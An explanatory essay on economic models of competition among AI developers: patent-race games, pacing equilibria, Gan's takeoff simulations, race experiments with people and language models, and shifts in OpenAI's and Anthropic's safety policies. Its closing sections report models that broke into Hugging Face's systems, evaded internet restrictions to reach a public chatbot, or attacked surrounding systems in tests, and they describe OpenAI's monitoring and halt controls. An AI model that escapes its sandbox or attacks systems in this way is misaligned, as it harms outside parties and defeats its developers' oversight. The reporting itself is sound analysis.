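Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10, every company loses 20 in a catastrophe, and building AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. The expected value of building AGI is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2, so a company with no rivals wouldn't build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out can expect to lose 8, while one that joins with an even chance of winning can expect to lose only 5. Joining is still better if the added competition raises the chance of catastrophe to 50%, since the expected loss is then 7.5. Joining is therefore a sensible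 decision for the company, even though it makes everyone else less safe and fails the test for building first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources have the opposite effect on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few companies. They also find that a company which can convincingly commit to going slower may get its rivals to slow down as well. This gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, although here the rivals become safer because they are under less pressure, and they need not admire or copy the careful company.

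### When racing stops being a dilemma

In Abraham and colleagues' payoff table, described earlier, the pressure to race weakens as arriving second becomes more valuable. If arriving second were worth 7 instead of 2, racing against a restrained rival would gain a developer only 0.75, and even a catastrophe cost of 1 would turn the game into a stag hunt. If arriving second were better than arriving first, perhaps because the follower could learn from the leader's mistakes, developers would have no reason to race to be first.

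The table also assumes that one racer causes as much danger as two. Suppose instead that the catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 1 if one developer races and by 4 if both do. If its rival races, a developer then gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. Each still wants to race if the other holds back, so the game becomes chicken, in which each side hopes the other will back down.

In another version, the competitors choose a pace and keep to it for as many rounds as AGI takes to arrive, and they earn income along the way. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

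((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. C is a developer's income per round if both hold back, and F is its income if it races while its rival holds back. With the original prizes of 10 and 2 and a catastrophe cost of 1, the expression in square brackets is 1. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, a developer must earn at least 1 more per round by holding back than by racing. If the chance is one in ten, the gap needs to be only about 0.11. Restraint is easier when AGI is likely to be further off, but only if developers earn more in the meantime by holding back than by racing.

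### Near and distant finishes

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also found that timing matters, using an evolutionary model. Developers in the model follow fixed rules of behaviour instead of calculating an equilibrium, and they tend to imitate whoever is doing best. One rule is always to be careful, which costs money in every round. Another is always to be careless, which makes a developer s times faster but gives it a probability p of losing everything it has earned. Under a third rule, a developer is careful in the first round and then does whatever its rival did in the round before.

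If the race will end soon, the prize for winning outweighs everything else. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless developers share it s times sooner, but each loses its half with probability p. Mutual care is therefore better for both developers if p is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so care spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

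If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, carelessness is so likely to end badly that developers give it up on their own. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if they were careful, but most end up careless. Copying the rival does not help, because by the second round the careless developer has a winning lead.

Han and colleagues say that regulators should let developers take the risk when it is below 33%, because the average payoff is then highest if all developers are careless. But that average covers only the developers and leaves out the possible harm to everyone else, so it can't show that the risk is acceptable to society.

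If the finish is distant, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and a careless developer risks losing many rounds of it. Reciprocity also works in a long race, because a developer that copies its rival loses a little in the first round and then stops giving the rival an advantage. In one simulation with a 60% chance of a setback, the careless rule dominated when the finish was near, and the two more careful rules dominated when it was distant. Adding more developers made the problem worse, because it takes only one careless developer to beat the rest in a short race.

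*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, suggests that advertising AGI as imminent might speed up the race and reduce precautions. Developers who believe the claim will be tempted to act as if the finish were near, whether or not it is. The model can't show that real people respond this way, so experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) are useful.

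### Do the assumptions hold?

These models are based on the economics of patent races, in which the first company to make an invention gets the largest reward, so every company has a reason to hurry. In these models, hurrying also makes the invention more dangerous, often for the losers as well as the winner.

So far the AI market has not had a single winner. Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues, and a developer that falls a few months behind can still sell its models. Being second is therefore valuable, which weakens the case for racing. The usual reply is that the real race is for a later system, one able to improve itself or give its owner a lead that nobody could close. That may be true, and developers who believe it will act as if only one of them can win. The models of racing then apply best to the period just before such a system is built, which is also when carelessness would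 do the most harm.

Models of AI competition assume a trade-off between safety and speed. This assumption can hold even though some safety work helps a developer, for example by making its AI systems more reliable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that safety work only has to contribute less to speed than other ways of spending the money. Competition can affect the safety work that does not pay for itself.

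The third assumption, that a catastrophe harms all competitors equally, fits human extinction or a war much better than a data leak. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to companies, points out that the model makes this assumption by giving every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster. If a disaster harmed only the team that caused it, each team would be more careful, because a team that lost the race would not be harmed by its rival's mistakes. In the worked example, safety would rise from 0.625 to 0.7 and the chance of disaster would fall from 37.5% to 30%. Making developers pay for the harm they cause should have a similar effect, but no company could pay for the largest catastrophes.

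### When safety sells

In all these models, a developer that spends more on safety falls behind. But customers may prefer a safer product, and the extra revenue can offset some of that disadvantage. In the worked example, if sales offset three-eighths of the score a team loses for each unit of safety, both teams would choose full precautions without any agreement or regulation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from its competitors, so each agency spends more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profits. Competition can also discourage investment in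 safety by reducing businesses' profits, but the general finding is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

For errors like these, more competitors do not always mean less care. Mutual restraint also becomes easier in Abraham and colleagues' model, because careful developers can earn more while they wait for AGI. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and the earlier results still hold for those. Customers will pay to avoid a chatbot that embarrasses them, but they have much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. They may also have no way to check that the chance is actually lower.

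In Tsoy's model, the company that trains the language model has the weakest incentive to prevent even ordinary errors. Its safety work benefits every business that uses the model, but it must bargain with each of them over fees and keeps only part of the gain, so it may spend too little on safety. Frontier developers are in this position whenever they sell other businesses access to their models.

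## How much does competition speed up development, and can rivals restrain themselves?

Real developers can watch one another and change speed from month to month, which might make restraint easier than it is for the teams in one-shot race models. Two economics papers from late 2026 model speed directly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much longer competing companies would take in one scenario if a common rule set their pace.

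### When two rivals would hold back

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good can strike at any time, at a rate λ called the hazard. Pacing means advancing at speed g, which keeps the companies on the threshold.

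A company's profits grow at rate α if it races while its rival stands still, and shrink at rate β if it stands still while its rival races. Because α is larger than β, profits still grow when both race, at rate α − β, and when both pace, at rate g(α − β). To a company that discounts the future at rate r, an income that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r + λ − k), where λ is the hazard rate of losing that income. Suppose the two companies are level and on the threshold.

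1. Racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) to each.
2. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each, because there is no hazard.
3. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side of this condition is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down together. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, they give up 0.5. If the hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 to each company and racing 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345, so both prefer pacing.

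This shared preference is enough to make pacing an equilibrium, but it does not rule out racing. A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, or 1.0 in the example, because its rival does not slow down in return. Slowing down also improves safety only if the company is ahead, and only until the rival catches up. Suppose the company leads by 0.1. For each unit of its current profits, it can expect 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, but 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races at once.

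The example therefore has two cutoffs, at hazards of 0.5 and 1.0. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In this range, each company can deter the other from racing by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is credible because the best response to a racer is to race. Above 1.0, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, since even a leader whose rival never stops racing would gain by holding back for a while.

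In practice, the hazard may grow as capabilities move further beyond the threshold. The same cutoffs then apply to the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

Faster safety research also encourages restraint. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because companies give up less growth by keeping pace with safety research. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits, so a benefit-driven developer would be willing to keep that pace at a lower hazard.

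Restraint is harder the later it starts. Two equally advanced companies that are already above the threshold can pause until safety catches up, but they lose growth and remain in danger while they wait. With a hazard of 0.9, they would pause only if they were within about 0.06 of the threshold, and a race opens a gap that large in 0.12 units of time. After that they race forever, although both would have preferred never to start racing.

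### Hidden capabilities

The analysis so far assumes that each company sees its rival's progress immediately, but real developers have new models for some time before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only what a company has deployed, so a company can break a mutual restraint for L units of time before its rival notices. If the rival then responds by racing, the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g)L.

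With a hazard of 0.9, cheating is profitable in the example if the lag is longer than about 0.61. A lag of that length gives the cheater a lasting lead of 0.3 and profits over a third higher than if its rival had kept up. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about 0.09. These units don't convert to months, but companies need to detect cheating much faster when the danger is moderate. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but can't survive even a very short one if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

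Companies could therefore make restraint easier by committing to reveal their unreleased capabilities. They could do this through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model chose only once and could not punish a cheater later.

Faster detection can also have a drawback. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a company that stops development cannot restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race forever, because the first to stop loses ground while the other continues. A shorter delay reduces this loss. But if each company suspects that the other might never stop, a shorter delay also means it loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate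 levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only a further improvement restores it.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan follows three identical companies through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed research share, the fraction of its computing power it uses to make its models more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. With a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

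Halving the research share does not double this time. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but four times as much of it only doubles the speed of research. At a fixed research share, the capacity for research therefore doubles every year. The number of months, T, that the takeoff period lasts at a research share x is given by

2^(T/12) − 1 = √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

For a share of 25%, the right-hand side is 1.414 × 1.828 = 2.59, so 2^(T/12) is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months. If computing power did not grow, the same cut would stretch 18 months to about 25. A company that slows down reaches each later stage with more computing power, which makes up part of the lost time.

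The danger in the model is that developers lose control of AI. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The value of a month is how much one more month of delay reduces H. At a 50% research share, this value is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month, so a one-month delay would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

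Delay lets safety researchers learn more before AI reaches each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of each level. At the 50% share, the benefit is about four times as large as the added exposure. If safety knowledge did not improve with time, delay would only add danger, and even companies acting together would not slow down.

A company slows down until the value of another month falls to what it loses by waiting that month. Gan calls this loss the hurdle. Under a common rule, all three companies use the research share that maximises their joint payoff. Their hurdle is then only 0.25% a month, the loss from receiving the payoff a month later.

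A racing company's hurdle is 8.3% a month, 33 times as high. Waiting for the payoff still accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because a catastrophe would ruin all three companies but each counts only its own loss. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for a commercial prize, which a late company is less likely to win. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

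| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month pace is best for the companies but may not be best for society, because it leaves out what the public would lose by waiting for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies. A rule that adds only one year achieves about 40% of the reduction in risk.

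The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Across the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap on average. The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the harm is three times as willing to take a risk for the prize.

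### How much depends on the assumptions

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, said it was "highly uncertain" and gave the figures only "for the sake of example". Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose a 50% research share.

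The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, and so, to a large extent, is the size of the contest's part of the hurdle. The calculation does show that if each month of delay were worth 8.3%, waiting costs and the hazard externality, which together make up 0.75% a month, could not explain such a fast race. The only other explanation in the model is the contest.

Gan also refits the model to a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed.

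| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Racing hurdle compared with the common rule's | 33 times | 6.9 times |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

With the lower risk, development is still much slower and safer under a common rule than in the race. But the rule reduces risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the hazard externality explains slightly more of that reduction than the contest does.

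If the risk is below about 12%, no level of competition would produce a 50% research share, because companies would race harder than that even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have median answers of 5% to 10%. Those answers are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but someone who accepts them has little reason to blame the race mainly on the commercial prize. At 10%, a common rule would still slow the companies down, since a month of delay would be worth 0.63%, more than the 0.25% they would jointly lose.

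### One company's restraint, and full openness

A single company acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve. That is a substantial benefit from one company in three, but the company finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%.

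Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful that one company's commitment could slow its rivals. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to restraint depends on the size of the prize compared with what every surviving company keeps. When the prize is smaller, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

In theory, full openness would do as much as a common rule. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, they would all work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so the race would end. The hazard externality would also disappear. In a race, a company's extra research brings its own finish forward by the full amount, but the company counts only a third of the harm. With a shared frontier, its research is a third of the total, so it moves the finish date by only a third as much. The company would then weigh speed against danger as the industry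 as a whole would.

Real releases fall short of this. Delaying publication gives the publisher a head start, and keeping some research private gives it a reason to hurry again. Published findings also reach foreign competitors. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the calculation leaves out people who might use published findings to do harm.

Foreign competitors are also a problem for the common rule. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country that starts six months behind and never slows down. After about 13.6 months, it would overtake companies that followed the 0.06% rule. The best constant research share that keeps the leading country ahead is 2.5%, which gives a 57% worldwide probability of catastrophe, compared with 80% if both countries race. This assumes that the danger from the rival's project ends once the leader finishes. If it continues, the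 57% becomes 83%. A rule that also raised the safety share to 25% would do better than slowing down alone. With a 5% research share, the risk would be 41%, again assuming the danger ends when the leader finishes.

### What the models predict about safety audits

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and outside audits that does not limit speed. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. Auditing a company's safety controls does not change what the company gains by arriving early or make it take its rivals' losses into account, so its hurdle stays at 8.3% a month.

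More safety work could make the race faster. Suppose the audits lead every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. With more safety knowledge building up anyway, another month of delay removes less danger, so the companies have less reason to wait. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, using all their remaining computing power, and the takeoff period shrinks to about 16 months. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but the same safety effort under a common rule would lower it to 4%.

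The jump to 75% is probably exaggerated, because companies in this model lose nothing by taking computing power from their customers, whereas real developers would lose the revenue that pays for their research. The model also leaves out what auditors might find and whom they would tell. Audits that gave rivals reliable information about unreleased capabilities could support restraint, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

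### Why the models disagree about self-restraint

The two models differ most in whether companies can respond to each other. Gan's companies each choose one research share for the whole takeoff period. None of them can speed up in response to a rival, so the threat of retaliation cannot enforce a promise to go slowly, and only a binding rule can. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the companies respond to each other continuously, and both stay slow because they fear restarting the race. Voluntary restraint therefore fails in Gan's model partly because the companies choose only once.

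The real industry has features of both. Developers can change their plans within months, but data centres and large training runs commit them for longer. There may also be a finish line, as in Gan's model, and Han and colleagues found that reciprocity works badly close to one.

The effect of better safety research also differs between the models. In the two-company model, it makes pacing easier to sustain because it raises the maximum safe speed. In Gan's model, companies face some danger at any speed, and they use part of each improvement in safety to go faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the companies speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

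Companies can therefore restrain themselves without government in principle, but the conditions are demanding. They must agree that the danger is serious, detect cheating quickly, and begin before capabilities have moved far beyond what safety research can handle. The proof also covers only two companies, while at least four compete at the front of the industry. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, neither model gives much reason to expect voluntary restraint to work.

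## Does competition make people and companies less careful?

In the models of racing described above, developers cut corners because they calculate that they will benefit. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless, and companies also have to consider customers, lawyers and regulators. Two recent studies put people and language models into a simplified AI race. The industry's record is harder to interpret, but it shows what companies did when being careful meant giving something up.

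### People in a race game

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the online experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and paired them anonymously. Each person played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Players also earned points each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known last round. The expected length of a race was nine rounds.

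The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and the two shared the prize if they were level. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of a setback.

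The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds and shows how many points a player could expect.

| Rival's choices | Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always Safe | always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| always Safe | Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| always Safe | always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| always Unsafe | always Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
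| always Unsafe | always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player can beat a rival who always plays safe by choosing Unsafe just once, which brings only a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest maximum risk. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, always choosing Unsafe is better than always playing safe, but only slightly when the maximum risk is 90%. The game therefore rewards a little carelessness at every level of risk.

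After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% versions, and found practically no difference. They added the 10% version later. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a very risky bet, as a measure of their appetite for risk. Their choice did not predict how they played.

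The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which would also make the two players' choices similar. When Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs in another analysis, the ratio fell to about 1.3. A result that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if players ignored their rivals.

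The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead tended to be more likely to choose Unsafe again, which may be because frequent Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

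Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so the patterns still need confirmation from a new experiment. Everyone in their experiment also had a rival, so it can suggest how people respond to a competitor's behaviour, but not whether competition itself makes people careless. Testing that would require some participants to play alone for the same money.

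### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time.

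The models differed from people more than the averages suggest. Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every sequence from Opus 5 fit one of two. Playing against a copy may have made the models look more uniform, since both sides started with the same tendencies.

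The evolutionary model of this game also predicts a sharp switch. In the version that Pham and colleagues rebuilt, players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Human players showed no such switch. Domingos and Han could fit the model to their data only by assuming that players' choices were very noisy and that strategies with higher payoffs spread only slightly faster than others. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about predictions, such as those of Han and colleagues, that depend on careless developers changing course once the risk passes a threshold.

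The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In some prompts, Pham and colleagues included a sentence describing how the executive running the company felt about risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but their choices could still depend more on the words "safe" and "unsafe" than on any strategy.

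In another test with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that care declines steadily as more teams join, which these results do not show. But the payments also changed with the number of companies, so the experiment is a poor test of that prediction.

### From games to companies

The experiment's participants could earn a few pounds and never met their rivals. A frontier developer has billions at stake, and its safety decisions pass through researchers, managers, lawyers and a board. Participants could also be careless without breaking a law or losing customers, so the game may exaggerate how careless companies would be.

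It may also understate the problem, because a setback in the game hurt only the careless winner, while a real catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

The experiment's most useful finding for judging AI developers is that competitors copy each other. If companies behave like the pairs in the experiment, we would expect a developer to relax or tighten its precautions after a rival does the same. Observers can check the industry's record for this pattern, though there are few companies and every change has several possible causes. For each change, it helps to ask what the company would have done without any rivals.

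### Shorter tests before release

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4, and one of them called the new schedule "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

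City AM linked the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. A tester cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* blamed demand for the models. OpenAI replied that it had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a technical reason for testing faster. The company said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up. It said it would also continue to run slower tests led by experts. An improved version of an existing model may need less testing than a new generation such as GPT-4, so six months of testing is a demanding standard for every release.

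A company with no rivals would also want cheaper tests and earlier sales of a popular product, but it could wait a few months without losing customers to anyone else. Competition therefore probably gave OpenAI more to lose by testing thoroughly, although this episode can't show how much it shortened the tests. The four press accounts all rely on one newspaper's sources, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

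### Promises that depend on rivals

The same update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, contains a more direct link between competition and care. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks in the outside world have changed.
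2. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Once a rival has released a capable model with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model frustrate legitimate users and do little to stop the criminal.

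The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the AI itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poorly safeguarded system has a 10% chance of escaping its developer's control. With two such systems, the chance that at least one escapes is 19% if their failures are independent, so the second developer's carelessness nearly doubles the danger. The framework covers AI that improves itself as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the clause applies to them all in the same way.

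The fourth condition prevents the worst kind of spiral, in which two developers with this clause keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain more careful than the other. But if every careful developer adopted the clause, they could all relax their safeguards until they were only slightly more careful than the least careful company. Much would depend on how strictly they read the third condition, and OpenAI's own leaders have the final say on whether its safeguards are sufficient.

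OpenAI does not appear to have relied on the clause when it released Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, in September 2026, since its published accounts of the model's safeguards do not mention the clause. The clause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its standards, but not that the pressure has lowered them in this way.

Other parts of a safety policy can weaken for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its tools. It reserved the framework for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Someone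 could think these criteria are too narrow, or see them as a way to save work, without blaming competition.

Anthropic also made a promise depend on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version in February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause alone. Anthropic defended the change with the build-first argument, saying that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

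Here the company itself gives competition as the reason, which is stronger evidence than a journalist's guess. But a developer has reason to prefer that explanation, because "our rivals would not stop" sounds better than "stopping would cost us too much revenue" or an admission that the original promise was too ambitious. The promise also became harder to keep as models grew more capable, which would have happened even without rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic considers its commitment to safe scaling unchanged.

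### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Competition does not always keep frontier developers from pausing. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped work that its rivals were continuing. The first pause came after one of its unreleased models, during a test of its hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. At about the same time, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework.

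| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run of that kind still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Said that Astra was at the Critical level but had sufficient safeguards for release |
| By 11 September | Released Astra |
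| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

This training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff were expected to stop an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was a false alarm.

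These costs are evidence of care, but OpenAI had other reasons to accept them. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own policy had already committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had told the public that Astra might have reached that threshold, so continuing as before would have openly broken a promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the policy required the slowdown. Even if OpenAI slowed down because of the policy, the slowdown is evidence that a voluntary policy can restrain a company during a race.

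OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to pause. A model that breaks into another company's systems can lead to lawsuits and frighten customers, and one that can escape a test environment may also be able to damage its developer's network. But a company that repairs its defences after a break-in may still take too little care over the risks it imposes on others.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the second pause began after an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can also cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

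A shortage of computing power may have made this pause cheaper for OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Computing power not used to train a new model can serve paying customers, at least where the same chips suit both jobs. But the shortage came after Astra's release, so it does not explain the August pause, and the timing of the second pause fits the security failure better than the shortage.

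The pauses were also short. Astra reached customers within five weeks of the first public warning about it, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards had improved. In a simulated version of the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A quick release after such results could reflect good engineering, but it could also reflect the pressure to sell a finished model, which makes favourable evidence easier to accept.

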